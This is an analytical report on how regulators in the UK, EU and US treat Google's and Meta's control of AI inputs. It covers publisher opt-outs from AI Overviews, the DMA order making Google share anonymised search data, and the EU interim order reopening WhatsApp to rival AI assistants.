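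Most of the order's provisions were due to take effect on 3 December 2026, six months after publication. Three days earlier, *Google muss ab 3. Dezember Klicks aus AI Overviews in Großbritannien ausweisen* (Dobler, 2026) advised German site owners to check how much of their traffic came from the UK, since Google would have to report clicks from AI Overviews there. The controls for individual pages are due on 3 March 2027. Google must report to the regulator on its compliance every six months in the first year.

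It is unclear how many publishers will use the opt-out. According to *Brussels is asking publishers whether Google's AI opt-out is any use* (Stanciuc, 2026), a publisher that stays in lets Google answer readers' questions with its reporting, while one that leaves loses its place in the part of the page that people see first. Leaving doesn't remove the summary, because Google can write it from other sites. If all the large news publishers left together, AI Overviews would get worse and Google would have a reason to pay them, but a publisher that leaves alone mostly hurts itself. The CMA nonetheless expects the controls to strengthen publishers' position in negotiations with Google. It has said it will bring forward further measures on fair value if they don't, though some publishers wanted it to start on payment terms straight away.

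### The European Commission's investigation

On 9 December 2025, the European Commission opened a formal investigation into Google's use of publishers' pages and YouTube videos. It is examining whether Google uses the pages for AI answers, and the videos for training, without paying fairly or giving publishers and creators a real chance to refuse. It is also examining whether Google gives itself privileged access to content and so puts rival developers at a disadvantage. Fortune (2025) reports that officials are looking at whether Google trains on YouTube videos while shutting rival developers out. DW quoted Teresa Ribera, the competition commissioner, as naming both complaints.

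The legal basis is Article 102 of the EU treaty, on abuse of a dominant position, and Article 54 of the European Economic Area agreement, which extends the same rule to Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. The law firm Loyens & Loeff (2025) notes that opening a case does not prejudge its outcome. Rijo (2026), in *Google faces EU complaint from five French publisher groups over AI Overviews*, puts the maximum fine at 10 per cent of Google's worldwide annual revenue.

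Google responded that the complaint "risks stifling innovation in a market that is more competitive than ever". That is fair for AI products, where Google competes with OpenAI, Anthropic and many others, but it doesn't address where the content comes from. The Commission will want to show that Google is dominant in search or video hosting and uses that position to obtain material on terms nobody else could get. Dominance is easier to show in search, given the UK finding of entrenched market power, than in video hosting, where Google can point out that creators also upload to TikTok and Instagram and find an audience there.

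Google's June opt-out has become central to the publishers' half of the case. In July 2026 the Commission sent publishers a questionnaire, due by 28 August, asking whether they would use the opt-out and what would influence their decision. It also asked about Google's move in May to merge AI Overviews and AI Mode into one AI search. *EU antitrust regulators quiz publishers on Google's AI search opt-out* (2026), a Reuters report carried by The Express Tribune, said that the replies could determine the outcome and that Google could be fined if the opt-out falls short.

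Google launched AI Overviews in France on 22 July 2026, and in August a press trade association asked the national competition authority to make Google pay for them (Stanciuc, 2026, *French media ask the competition watchdog to make Google pay*). On 29 October five French publishing groups announced their own complaint to the Commission, saying that Google uses publishers' content to feed features likely to replace visits to their sites. Rijo points out that the groups have published neither the complaint nor any traffic figures, so outsiders can't yet judge the evidence. The investigation was still open at that point.

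Nearly everything made public in 2026 concerns publishers, who are well organised and can count lost visits. No comparable group is pressing the YouTube issue. Individual creators have little leverage over the platform that provides their income, and rival labs that complained would have to explain where they have been getting their own video.

### Two wrongs, and why one remedy may not cure both

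The Commission's complaints about the treatment of creators and the exclusion of rivals could each be true without the other. If YouTube let every AI company train on every upload, rivals would no longer be shut out, but creators would be worse off than they are now. If Google instead paid each creator well for an exclusive licence, creators would be satisfied while rivals would still be shut out.

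Lawyers treat harm to creators and harm to rivals as different kinds of abuse. An exploitative abuse harms the people a dominant firm deals with, here by taking their work on poor terms. An exclusionary abuse harms competitors and, through them, the public. To prove the first, the Commission has to say what fair terms would look like, which is difficult because there is hardly any market for training rights in home-made video. To prove the second, it has to show that YouTube's videos matter enough, and have few enough substitutes, that losing access to them weakens competition in AI.

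Google's defences against rivals and creators also conflict. Its best reply to rivals is that the videos belong to creators, who haven't agreed to let other companies train on them. That is a good reason for the ban, but also for asking creators before training Gemini on their videos. Its best reply to creators is that a licence to train is a fair exchange for free hosting, but this doesn't explain why other companies couldn't offer creators an exchange of their own.

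There is still a case for seeing the two practices as a single strategy. CADE Project's *European Commission opens antitrust investigation into Google* describes a possible dual advantage, in which Google has privileged access to the data and can also block rivals from it. Because creators can't refuse Google, it has what amounts to a compulsory licence, pays nothing for it, and never has to bid against other labs for their permission. Because those labs are mostly shut out, creators never find out what their permission is worth.

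Giving creators the right to refuse Google would address their complaint, at least about the lack of choice, but it would do very little for rivals. Suppose that, of every 1,000 videos, the owners of 100 would opt out of Google's training and the owners of 20 would turn on the setting that lets outside companies train on them. Today Google trains on all 1,000 and its rivals on 20. After the reform, Google would have 900 and its rivals still 20. Google would also keep the models it had already trained on all 1,000.

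Forcing YouTube to open its library to rivals might improve competition among labs, but more companies would be training on creators' work without asking or paying them. A regulator that addressed only the rivals' complaint could therefore leave creators worse off.

Consent does more for publishers, because other AI companies can get their pages without going through Google. Once a newspaper can refuse Google without losing search traffic, Google has to negotiate for its articles much as OpenAI does. The CMA lists a more level playing field between Google and its competitors among the benefits of its order. But an opt-out only limits what Google can use, without giving rivals anything. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI, 2026) similarly argued that the CMA's proposals for search as a whole would do little to make critical data available to competing search engines. An American court has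 gone further by ordering Google to share some search data.

On YouTube, a remedy for both complaints would need to apply the same consent rule to every company. Google would have to appear on the list of companies that creators can accept or refuse, with the same default as the others, and YouTube would have to deliver the videos to any company a creator had approved. YouTube already records permission for each video and each company, so much of the necessary system exists. The outcome would then depend mostly on the default. Having permission off by default would leave Google and its rivals equally short of video, while having it on would again leave creators to object after the fact.

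## Google Search: the order to share search data

Until 2024 Google kept its search logs, the records of what people type, what it shows them and what they click, almost entirely to itself. Outsiders had no way to get the logs, so Google didn't need a rule against training AI on them, as X did for posts and YouTube did for videos. The EU has ordered Google to give rival search engines and AI chatbots an anonymised copy from January 2027. The order bars those rivals from training general-purpose AI models on the data but doesn't place the same limit on Google.

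### What a search engine learns from its users

EU law divides search logs into four kinds of data. Query data is what a person typed, plus details such as language and device. Ranking data is the order of the results, and view data shows which ones the person saw. Click data shows which ones they opened and how soon they came back.

Together, these records show whether a search worked. Someone who types "jaguar" may want the animal or the car. If many people who type it click nothing and then search for something similar, the second query would make a good suggestion. According to PPC Land, a news site about online advertising that has covered the European Commission's reasoning in detail, the same records help an engine choose which pages to copy into its index, rank those pages and lay out the results.

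A chatbot that retrieves live information from the web benefits from these records too, because it has to find the right pages first. The Commission accepts that ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral's assistant have innovative language models, but argues that Google's chatbots are better at finding information on the web because Google has years of data on which results searchers chose.

Rivals can't collect as much search data because they have fewer users. Google handles about 90 per cent of the world's searches and Microsoft's Bing about 5 per cent, so Bing would need about eighteen months to record as many searches as Google does in one month. The gap matters most for rare queries. Of the different queries entered into Google over 13 months, 80 to 90 per cent were each typed by only one person, and a small engine may never see anything like them.

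Building an index without Google's help is also hard. Nearly every website admits Google's crawler, but many large sites admit only a handful of others. Most challengers therefore rely partly on syndication, which means sending their users' queries to a bigger search engine and showing its results. This exposes them to the bigger engine's prices. When Microsoft retired its Bing search APIs in August 2025, the replacement cost between 40 and 483 per cent more.

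### The offer that one company took up

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that imposes duties on gatekeepers, the online platforms so large that businesses depend on them to reach customers. It sets these duties in advance, whereas ordinary competition law examines a dominant firm's conduct case by case. The European Commission designated Google's parent company, Alphabet, as a gatekeeper in September 2023 for eight services, including Search, Android and YouTube, and the duties took effect in March 2024.

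Under Article 6(11), Google must give any rival search engine that asks access to its ranking, query, click and view data on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory (FRAND) terms. It must first anonymise the personal data, and according to the law's preamble it should do this "without substantially degrading the quality or usefulness of the data".

Google opened a licensing scheme the day before the duty took effect. It released a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same words in the previous 13 months. This removed 90 to 100 per cent of distinct queries but only 30 to 40 per cent of all searches, because popular queries account for much of the total. Rivals already see plenty of common queries, such as searches for the weather, but they lack the rare ones, and Google had removed almost all of those. Wolters Kluwer's *Rolling with the Punches* (2026),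 a legal analysis, reports that the search engine DuckDuckGo put the loss at more than 99 per cent, while Seznam, a Czech rival, considered about 2 per cent of the data useful.

Google released the remaining data once a quarter, so it was 4.5 months old on average when it arrived, and it consisted of averages and counts rather than individual searches. Google refused to license it to chatbot providers because it classed chatbots as virtual assistants rather than search engines. A company with European search revenue between €50 million and €500 million would have paid about €3.3 million for one quarter's full data, and a company with more than €1 billion would have paid about €9.9 million. Only one company took a licence, and it bought a small sample.

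Google defended its threshold as the state of the art and invited critics to suggest something better. The privacy problem was real, because rare queries are the most likely to identify someone, but Google's method also treated unusual combinations of ordinary words as private information.

### What Google must share from January 2027

The Commission opened formal proceedings in January 2026, published draft measures in April and adopted its decision on 16 July. A decision of this type sets out how a gatekeeper must carry out a duty. It carries no fine and is not a finding that Google broke the law. A week later, the Commission separately fined Google €460 million under the same Act for favouring its own services in search results.

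The European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, a set of questions and answers about the decision, lists the conditions for recipients:

- They must run a search engine in the EU. A chatbot with a search function counts.
- They must have done so for two years, or be less than two years old with more than €50 million in investment.
- They must have averaged at least 50,000 monthly users in the EU over the past year.
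- They must not be under EU sanctions, or under the control of a country that poses a serious security or data-protection risk.
- They must protect the data to European standards wherever they process it.

OpenAI, which had complained to the Commission in 2025 about its access to data, easily meets the user threshold, with a declared 159.1 million monthly ChatGPT users in the EU. But the thresholds will exclude some small companies with good technology and little money. Google also does the initial vetting itself, even though it competes with the applicants. Wolters Kluwer's *The European Commission Hits the Nail on the Head* objects that public authorities, not a private company, should judge whether a foreign state controls an applicant.

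#### The data

Google must share the same data it uses to improve its own search engine, except where anonymisation or technical limits prevent it. Recipients will get data on individual searches instead of quarterly averages. This includes the position of each result, the order of clicks, and how long people looked at something. The data covers AI Overviews and AI Mode, but for AI Mode it includes only the first query in a conversation.

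Google must also share where advertisements appeared and how people responded to them, but not the advertisers' links. The Commission gives the example of a search for "odm", which might refer to hockey or to a kind of manufacturer. Suppose 70 per cent of users click a sponsored hockey link, 10 per cent an ordinary hockey link and 20 per cent a link about manufacturers. A rival with no data on the advertisement would conclude that most people wanted manufacturers. If it has the data without the link, it at least knows that most people clicked an advertisement instead.

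Google doesn't have to hand over its algorithms or its index. For now, the order also leaves out searches made through the Gemini assistant. The Commission concluded that the duty to share data covers these searches, because Gemini is a way into Google Search, but it left the terms to later talks. This is a large gap, since one aim of the order is to stop Google's advantage in search from extending to its chatbots.

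#### Anonymisation

Google must put each search through four steps:

1. It removes identifiers such as account names and IP addresses, along with the exact time.
2. It splits the query into words, names, phone numbers and so on, and deletes the whole record unless more than 50 signed-in users have searched for every piece. It also deletes unusually long queries.
3. It checks that at least 1,000 signed-in users searched that day with the same language, region and type of device. If not, it replaces the region with the country, and if the group is still too small it deletes the record.
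4. It links no more than three queries from the same person, and only where one clearly leads to the next.

The second step keeps most of the rare queries. For example, under Google's old rule, the query "bus from dundrum to red cow", a journey across Dublin, would have been shared only if 30 people had typed exactly those words. Under the new rule, it's enough that more than 50 people have searched for each word, in any combination. The Commission estimates that the new rule removes 10 to 20 per cent of distinct queries, whereas Google's removed at least 90 per cent.

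#### Price and timing

Google may charge what it costs to prepare, store and deliver the data, plus a return no higher than its cost of capital. It had wanted a price based on the data's value, which it internally estimated at up to $20–25 billion. For very large recipients, Google may add a margin, up to the profit margin of its search business. Recipients count as very large if they meet the DMA's financial threshold for gatekeepers, €7.5 billion in yearly EU turnover or a market value of €75 billion, which OpenAI would probably meet.

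Recipients divide the common set-up costs equally, based on how many companies have qualified or begun an audit when the scheme opens. If those costs came to €12 million, six companies would pay €2 million each, and two would pay €6 million each. A small search engine would therefore pay less if the big AI companies applied too.

Each recipient can take the data for up to five years. Google had to finalise the dataset by November 2026 and must set a price by January 2027. Sharing must begin that month, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Recipients will get a new batch every day, but each search will be at least seven days old when they receive it. The Commission says the delay and the five-year limit give recipients a reason to build their own technology instead of relying on Google's.

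Because the price is low, Google will earn almost nothing from sharing the data, and it may lose users to stronger rivals. It therefore has a strong incentive to deliver the data late or degrade it. By contrast, as Wolters Kluwer points out, an ordinary patent owner wants more licensees and is tempted to overcharge them. Recipients get no temporary access during a price dispute.

### A training ban that binds only recipients

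Recipients may use the data only to improve their search services. The Commission lists three prohibited uses: training general-purpose AI models, improving unrelated services such as advertising, and systematically copying Google's results.

A chatbot company can use the shared search data to train a system that ranks pages. It can also fine-tune chatbot models on the data, provided it tests that they don't reproduce it in ways that could identify people. It can't use the data to train the general-purpose language model that the chatbot is built on.

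The order's distinction between improving search and training a general model is easy to follow when search and language are separate programs, but harder when one model decides whether to search, writes the query, reads the results and picks the useful ones. Using the shared data to teach that model to write better queries improves search, which the order allows, but also changes the general model, which the order forbids. A careful company would probably use the data only in a small separate model and accept a weaker product. Google doesn't face this problem because the restriction applies only to companies that receive the data.

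The Commission's explanation of the decision lists no comparable limit on Google, because this type of decision specifies how Google must share data and doesn't regulate what Google does with its own copy. Other EU rules do restrict Google's use of that copy. Article 5(2) of the DMA stops a gatekeeper from using personal data from one designated service in another service that it provides separately, unless the user consents. Google would presumably need that consent to use a person's searches in the Gemini app, but not in AI Mode, which it treats as part of Search. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, also restricts the reuse of personal data for new purposes. But neither law bans training general-purpose models as such, and neither covers data that Google has truly anonymised, which is the kind of data a rival is barred from training on.

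| | Google | A recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | All of them | Those that pass the filters |
| Freshness | As soon as its systems can process them | At least seven days old |
| Linked searches | Whole sessions | Three at most |
| Permitted use | Anything privacy law allows | Improving its search service |
| Storage | No limit in the order | Deletion after 13 months |
| Outside checks | The Commission may audit its costs | An independent audit before access, within six months and then yearly |

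The ban doesn't quite meet the definition of an asymmetric term, because the Commission, not Google, wrote it. But Google's earlier licence already let recipients use the data only to improve a search engine for European users, so the Commission kept a restriction that Google had chosen.

There are good reasons for the restriction. Article 6(11) exists to help search engines compete, and Google would have a much stronger case in court if the Commission made it supply training material for language models. The restriction also protects privacy, because erasing the data after 13 months wouldn't undo a model's training on it.

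The ban probably hinders rivals little in pretraining, since short queries and lists of links are poor training text for a language model. It hinders them more at the later stages, when developers teach a model what people want and which answers satisfy them, because search logs record both on an enormous scale. The Commission hasn't shown that Google trains Gemini's general model on its search logs. If Google did, its rivals would have no lawful way to do the same with the shared data. A fairer rule would apply the same limit to Google's use of its European search logs, at least for models it uses outside Search.

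The audit rules are also stricter for recipients than for Google. In *Google faces no external audit on EU search data, DuckDuckGo says*, Rijo (2026) reports that DuckDuckGo has asked who will check Google's self-reported cost and filtering figures. Google must tell recipients every quarter how much data each filter removed, and the Commission can audit its costs. But an independent auditor must approve a recipient before it sees any real searches, while Google's figures are accepted unless the Commission decides to check them.

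### Whether the data is anonymous enough

Google's main objection is privacy. It argues that the law requires it to make identification practically impossible before it shares the data, and that a contract can't make up for data that can still be linked to someone. The Commission thinks Google must hide the searcher's identity, but not that of everyone named in a search. If someone looks up the footballer Kylian Mbappé, his name may stay in the data, and the recipient must then handle it under the GDPR. The Commission also relies on contracts and audits to remove any risk that remains after filtering.

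In April 2026 Google told the press that its security team had needed less than two hours to undo the draft measures and link searches to named people, including some searches about pregnancy. The Commission, however, says Google went on testing for at least two months, with 10 to 15 engineers and outside experts, and without any of the safeguards that recipients must have. It also says Google picked worst cases and did not show that an attacker could find a chosen person or identify people in large numbers. Google tested the draft, which required groups of only 50 users, whereas the final decision requires 1,000.

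The Commission hired two experts to try to link separate searches by the same person, the method attackers used to identify people in the supposedly anonymous search logs that AOL released in 2006. For searches on related topics in a group of 1,000, the experts' guesses were right as little as 10 per cent of the time, and for unrelated ones they did little better than chance. Google found an error in their report, which gave a 20 per cent success rate for very similar searches in a group of 5,000 when the true figure was about 50 per cent. Very similar searches reveal less about a person than unrelated ones, so the error doesn't defeat the Commission's case, but it shows that some linking remains possible.

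Google's best argument is that a dishonest recipient could compare Google's data with its own logs. Recipients are search engines, and many of their users also use Google. The contract forbids such comparisons and requires recipients to keep Google's data on a separate system, but Google says neither it nor the Commission could reliably detect a breach.

Some outsiders share the concern. Wolters Kluwer calls the measures real progress but is unsure whether they meet the GDPR's standard, noting that a query made up entirely of common words can still be unique. In *The DMA Compliance Trap* (2026), EPICENTER, a network of free-market think tanks, sees a conflict between the duty to share and the GDPR's rules on anonymisation and on using data only for its original purpose. The Knight-Georgetown Institute (2026) is more favourable to the draft. It calls the measures an important first step and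 asks for a clearer account of their scope and anonymisation method.

Google damaged its credibility during the public consultation. It contacted more than 60 outside parties, including academics, think tanks and advertisers, and at least 30 of them then contacted the Commission. Google confirmed that it had paid several respondents for taking part. One of its leaflets warned that the data would be released "in the wild", although only audited companies under contract would get it. The Commission says it still judged every submission on its merits.

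The privacy risk looks modest, and the Commission has reduced it a great deal since April. Google's warnings about it deserve less weight than an independent expert's, because the strictest privacy rule would also leave Google's rivals with no useful data.

### Google's appeal

Google challenged the order at the EU's General Court in September 2026. It also challenged a second decision from July, which requires it to give rival AI assistants the same access to Android features that Gemini has. In a statement quoted in *Google Appeals European Commission's DMA Requirement To Share Search History Data* (Schwartz, 2026), the company said the Commission would force it to share "people's private search history without sufficient anonymization". The Commission says recipients will get no search histories, only separate queries and chains of up to three queries.

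An appeal doesn't suspend a Commission decision, so Google asked the court for interim measures, a temporary order that would let it withhold the data until the judges decide the case, according to *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026), a report in The News International. The court had not announced a decision on that request by early December, so the January deadline still stood.

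To win a suspension, Google has to show both that it has a plausible case and that it would otherwise suffer serious and irreparable harm before the judgment, according to an order in the BAILII case-law database. Google has a good argument that the harm would be irreparable, since nobody can make a rival forget what it has learned. But the test is about harm to the applicant, and in public Google has mostly talked about harm to its users. It would do better to stress its own losses, such as rivals learning from the output of its ranking system.

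One precedent is discouraging for Google. In February 2024 the court's president refused to suspend the DMA's obligations for ByteDance, TikTok's owner, while it contested its designation as a gatekeeper, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The General Court dismisses TikTok's request for interim measures*. The court did agree to hear that case faster than usual. A short pause is also possible. HSF Kramer's *Handle with care* (2020) describes how the president briefly suspended the Commission's demands for Facebook documents while considering a similar request.

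### The American order

The United States reached a similar remedy through an antitrust case. In August 2024 Amit Mehta, a federal judge in Washington, ruled that Google had illegally maintained a monopoly in search. In September 2025 he ended its exclusive distribution contracts and ordered it to share some of its search index and user-interaction data with "qualified" competitors.

Unlike the European order, the American order gives rivals part of Google's index and lets them buy syndicated results and advertisements from Google while they build their own systems. A new search company can therefore offer decent answers at once. European recipients get a far more detailed record of user behaviour, but must turn it into a better search engine by themselves.

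In other respects the American order is narrower. Mehta left out advertising data and limited the datasets "to tailor the remedy to its anticompetitive conduct", according to PPC Land's *Google appeals DOJ search ruling*. An American judge must fit a remedy to the violation, while the Commission only had to explain how Google should meet an existing duty. Gabriel Weinberg, DuckDuckGo's chief executive, called the ruling insufficient. Both orders include AI companies among the recipients of the data. Google objected in court papers that Mehta had gone too far by including generative AI firms such as OpenAI, according to Telecomlive's *Google asks US judge to defer order forcing it to share data*.

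Google filed notice of appeal on 16 January 2026 and asked Judge Mehta to pause the sharing and syndication during the appeal. Writing for the company, Mulholland (2026) gave privacy as a reason in *Why we’re appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*. Google also stressed its own losses to the judge. According to MediaPost's *Google Presses Judge To Lift Data-Sharing Mandate*, its lawyers called disclosing confidential business information to competitors a textbook form of irreparable harm. Google needs the same kind of argument in the EU courts in Luxembourg.

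Google was still pursuing its American appeal in September 2026. If the appeals court overturns the finding of monopoly, the order to share data will end too. The European duty doesn't depend on a finding of wrongdoing, and it lasts for as long as Google Search remains a designated service.

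## Meta: the ban on rival assistants in WhatsApp

Meta owns WhatsApp, a messaging app with more than 3 billion monthly users, and builds its own AI assistant, Meta AI. The input it controls here is mainly access to users. In October 2025 Meta barred rival general-purpose assistants, meaning chatbots that answer questions on any subject, from the interface that outside companies use to connect to WhatsApp. In June 2026 the European Commission ordered Meta to let them back in for free while the Commission investigates. The order is provisional, but it is the fullest ruling so far on a platform that changed its terms to restrict AI rivals.

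### From an open channel to a ban

Companies use the WhatsApp for Business API to exchange messages with WhatsApp users from their own systems. An airline can send boarding passes through it, and an AI company can offer a chatbot that people message like any other contact. Meta opened the API to businesses of all sizes in May 2022. *The price of an open door (WhatsApp AI assistants, AT.41034)*, by the competition scholar Thibault Schrepel (2026), lists the assistants that followed: Luzia in April 2023, Microsoft's Copilot in autumn 2024, OpenAI's ChatGPT in December 2024 and Perplexity in April 2025. From November 2024 Meta charged nothing for their replies.

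Meta changed its terms on 15 October 2025. The resulting ban applied immediately to assistants new to WhatsApp, and from 15 January 2026 to those already there. PPC Land's *WhatsApp bars AI chatbots as Meta solidifies messaging monopoly* (2026) quotes the new terms, which bar AI providers whose technology is the "primary (rather than incidental or ancillary) functionality" on offer. A travel company may still run a booking bot. A shop's bot that also answers general questions is harder to classify, and Meta decides whether the ban covers it.

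The ban meets the definition of an asymmetric term more clearly than Slack's rules do. Meta controls access to WhatsApp's users and offers them its own general assistant there, but forbids others to do the same. The terms have no clause exempting Meta AI and don't need one, because Meta put its assistant directly into the app.

The AI companies had no contractual protection. The terms that Meta (2025) published on the day of the ban let it change the agreement by giving notice, and a business consents by continuing to use the service. Meta can also end the agreement for any reason on 30 days' notice. Zapia, an assistant that counted its WhatsApp users in the millions, stopped operating there on 15 January, according to its blog post. Other companies complained to the Commission, including the Interaction Company of California, maker of the assistant Poke, the French start-up Agentik and a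 Spanish rival (The News International, *EU orders Meta to allow free WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*, 2026).

### The separate ban on training

According to PPC Land, Meta's terms also bar businesses from allowing "Business Solution Data", even in anonymous or aggregated form, to be used to create, train or improve an AI system, except to fine-tune a model for their own exclusive use. This data appears to include the messages themselves, because the terms exempt the content of message threads from a different restriction on the same data.

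A rival assistant that gets back onto WhatsApp could therefore answer people's questions there but not train its general model on what they wrote. Meta, by contrast, announced in April 2025 that it would train its models on Europeans' questions to Meta AI. Its advantage comes from these conversations with the assistant, since WhatsApp encrypts personal messages so that Meta can't read them. PPC Land's argument that Meta can learn from billions of WhatsApp interactions is too broad for that reason.

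The Commission's order concerns access and price. It restores the terms in force before 15 October 2025, so its effect on training depends on whether those terms already included the training clause. This matters for small assistants because their users' corrections and follow-up questions are among the few data sources they have that larger competitors don't.

### A fee in place of the ban

The Commission opened its investigation on 4 December 2025 and sent Meta formal objections on 9 February 2026. On 4 March Meta lifted the ban in Europe but began charging AI companies between €0.0490 and €0.1323 per message, depending on the country.

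Meta's *New pricing policy for AI Providers leveraging the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) gives an example in which a user sends one prompt, the assistant answers in three messages, and Meta charges the provider three times. At the March rates, that answer would have cost the provider between 15 and 40 cents. A user who received ten messages a day would have cost it about €15 to €40 a month, before the cost of running the model, which is more than most companies that offer a free assistant could afford.

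According to Meta (2026), other businesses could reply to users for free from 1 November 2024 until 1 October 2026. In March 2026 a hotel could answer a guest for free, with or without AI, while a company offering a general assistant paid for every reply. Meta charged only the companies that compete with Meta AI, which is the strongest evidence that the fee did more than recover costs.

The Commission treated the fee as "equivalent to a refusal to provide access". Teresa Ribera (2026), in *Press remarks by Executive Vice-President Ribera on the imposition of interim measures*, said rivals could not sustain it economically. This step is essential to the case, since otherwise a company forbidden to ban rivals could charge them a price that nobody can pay. Meta suspended the fee on 13 May, offering a month of free access while it discussed commitments, which are binding promises a company can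 make to settle a case. On 9 June the Commission made free access compulsory.

### Two tests for refusing a rival

EU law protects a dominant firm's freedom to keep what it builds for its own use. In *Bronner* (1998), the publisher of a small Austrian newspaper wanted a larger rival to deliver its paper to homes along with the rival's own. The EU's Court of Justice held that refusing would be an abuse only under strict conditions. One was that the delivery service be indispensable, meaning that the publisher had no actual or potential substitute for it. The publisher didn't meet that condition because it could still use the post, shops and kiosks.

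The *Android Auto* judgment (February 2025) concerned Google's system for using phone apps on a car's screen. Google had kept out an app from the energy company Enel X that helped drivers find and book charging points. The Court held that Enel X did not have to show that Android Auto was indispensable, because Google had developed it for other companies' apps.

The Commission's case against Meta combines the two rulings as follows:

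1. Meta has been dominant in consumer messaging apps across the European Economic Area (EEA) since at least January 2023.
2. Under *Bronner*, a rival must prove indispensability when a dominant firm developed infrastructure for its own needs and wants to keep it to itself.
3. Under *Android Auto*, the rival need not prove this when the firm developed the infrastructure so that third parties could use it. Having already let others in is evidence of that purpose.
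4. Meta developed the WhatsApp for Business API for third parties and kept it open to them from at least May 2022 until October 2025.
5. The Commission therefore only has to show that Meta's conduct departs from competition on the merits, which means winning customers with a better or cheaper product, and is capable of excluding rivals.
6. The ban left Meta AI as the only general assistant on WhatsApp, and the fee had the same effect in practice.

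The Commission concluded that Meta was, at first sight, abusing its dominance.

The choice of test probably decides the case. People in the EU can already use ChatGPT through its own app and website, so OpenAI could hardly argue that it can't exist without WhatsApp. Smaller assistants designed for messaging apps have a better argument, but they too could build their own apps. According to MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*, Meta argued that WhatsApp access was unnecessary. That would have been a strong defence under *Bronner*. Under the Commission's test, Meta has to argue that shutting rivals out of WhatsApp couldn't weaken them, which is hard because the app has 3 billion users.

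Before the Commission published its full reasoning on 20 October, the law firm Steptoe described Meta's conduct as a refusal to supply and expected the main investigation to depend on whether access was "genuinely indispensable". In the published decision, the Commission held that "access does not need to be indispensable". Indispensability may still decide the case, because the EU courts could rule that *Bronner* applies.

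Meta's strongest argument is against the fourth premise. It can say that it built the API for businesses to serve their customers, not for rivals to distribute a competing product. The Commission can answer that Meta's terms did not restrict general assistants before October 2025, and that Meta carried several for years. *Android Auto* also favours the Commission. Google's system had supported media and messaging apps, and the Court did not require Google to have built it for charging apps.

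### What Schrepel found in 73 earlier cases

To see how far this departs from past practice, Schrepel analysed 108 Commission decisions and EU court judgments on access to a dominant firm's input. They cover 73 cases, starting with *Commercial Solvents* in 1974. For each he recorded the history of access, the legal test, the price and the design of the remedy.

Several earlier cases, including ones against Microsoft and IBM, also involved a dominant firm that had stopped supplying an existing customer. The Commission and the courts applied the ordinary law on refusals to supply in those cases. Past supply could count in the customer's favour, but the customer still had to pass the demanding test. In *Watch Repair*, about watchmakers that stopped selling spare parts to independent repairers, the Commission held that past supply was not enough on its own.

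In the WhatsApp decision, the Commission set aside the refusal test because Meta had developed the API for others and let them use it. Schrepel calls this approach new. Of the 676 Commission decisions he examined, only the WhatsApp decision cites *Android Auto*.

The courts had already narrowed *Bronner* in other ways. It doesn't cover a firm that grants access on unfair terms, or one that controls publicly funded infrastructure it doesn't own. The Commission therefore extended a trend that the Court had started. Still, the WhatsApp decision applies the reasoning of *Android Auto*, which concerned an app that Google had never admitted, to a company that withdrew access.

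### The incentive to invest

Dominant firms regularly argue that a duty to share discourages investment, both by the company that must let rivals use whatever it builds and by the rivals that can rely on its work. This concern is a large part of the reason for *Bronner*.

The Commission answered that Meta had "already made the business and investment decision to grant access". It held that once a dominant firm has voluntarily opened such a platform, it can't later argue that access would reduce its incentive to invest. According to Schrepel, this goes further than *Android Auto*, which only limited the weight of the argument.

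The answer works for Meta's past spending, since Meta built the API and admitted outsiders without being ordered to, but it doesn't settle how other companies will behave in future. A company designing an API today knows that if it opens the API widely and later becomes dominant, it may lose the right to close it. Its lawyers will advise it to exclude AI assistants from the start or to open the API only to named partners. Users would then lose services that a more relaxed rule would have allowed.

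That drawback is probably small for a platform like WhatsApp, because the owner profits from being open. PPC Land quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as telling investors in 2025 that business messaging "should be the next pillar of our business", and Meta can't have that business without outside companies. The drawback is more serious when the owner gains little from opening up, for example when researchers or small developers want an experimental feed of data.

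### Meta's objections

#### Technical load

Meta said assistants had burdened its systems with more messages and a greater need for support than it was ready for. This is plausible, since a person may message a chatbot twenty times a day but a shop only twice a year. But the complaint is a much better argument for limiting volume, or charging for the extra cost, than for a ban.

Meta AI's conversations also put load on Meta's servers, though they don't go through the Business API or its support staff. The Commission rejected Meta's argument, and Ribera said the company had given "no convincing justification" for its policy changes. She added that the order requires no new engineering because Meta only has to return to what it was doing before.

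#### Free use of a paid product

When the Commission issued the order, Meta told the Associated Press that OpenAI and other very large companies could now use its paid product for free. Meta called this "regulatory overreach subsidized by the many European companies that pay" in the statement, which ABC News carried in *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026).

The objection was weak in June, because those European companies paid only for messages they initiated, such as marketing, and assistants on WhatsApp mostly reply. It has since become stronger. Meta's *Pricing on the WhatsApp Business Platform* (2026) sets out a charge for replies from 1 October 2026, after the first 1,000 that each business phone number sends in a month. A European shop with many customers now pays to answer them, while OpenAI pays nothing. Meta created that difference by changing its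 general prices, but the order prevents it from extending the change to assistants.

Schrepel points out that no earlier Commission order under Article 102 had set a price of zero, and that the Commission has left open what fee would be lawful. In *Android Auto*, the Court had accepted that Google could, where relevant, ask for appropriate payment for building what an outside app needed. In its Google search order, made under the Digital Markets Act five weeks after the WhatsApp order, the Commission let Google recover its costs and charge the largest recipients a margin.

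There is a practical case for a zero fee. Meta charged nothing before the dispute, and an interim order has to be quick to write and easy to check. A cost-based fee would have needed months of argument over Meta's accounts, during which rivals would have stayed out or paid Meta's fee. This reasoning works for a few months but is weaker over three years, the longest the order can last. Charging assistants the ordinary rate for replies would now answer Meta's complaint without excluding anyone. The ordinary rate Meta gives as an example, for Brazil, is 0.68 US cents, less than a seventh of the lowest fee it set for assistants in Europe. Rates vary by country, so the comparison is rough.

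#### Assistants for businesses

The order protects only general-purpose assistants, but Meta also competes with outside AI companies to supply the bots that answer businesses' customers. Since July 2026 it has offered Meta Business Agent, which costs a business roughly 4 to 5 US cents a message, including delivery. A business that uses another company's AI pays that company and, since October, also pays Meta for delivery.

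Meta estimates that 10,000 complex replies in Brazil cost about $968 with an outside AI and $400 to $500 with its own. Delivery makes up only $68 of the $968, so if Meta's estimate of outside AI costs is right, the delivery charge gives its own product little advantage. Meta would gain much more by raising the charge, and its pricing calendar allows rate changes every quarter with a month's notice.

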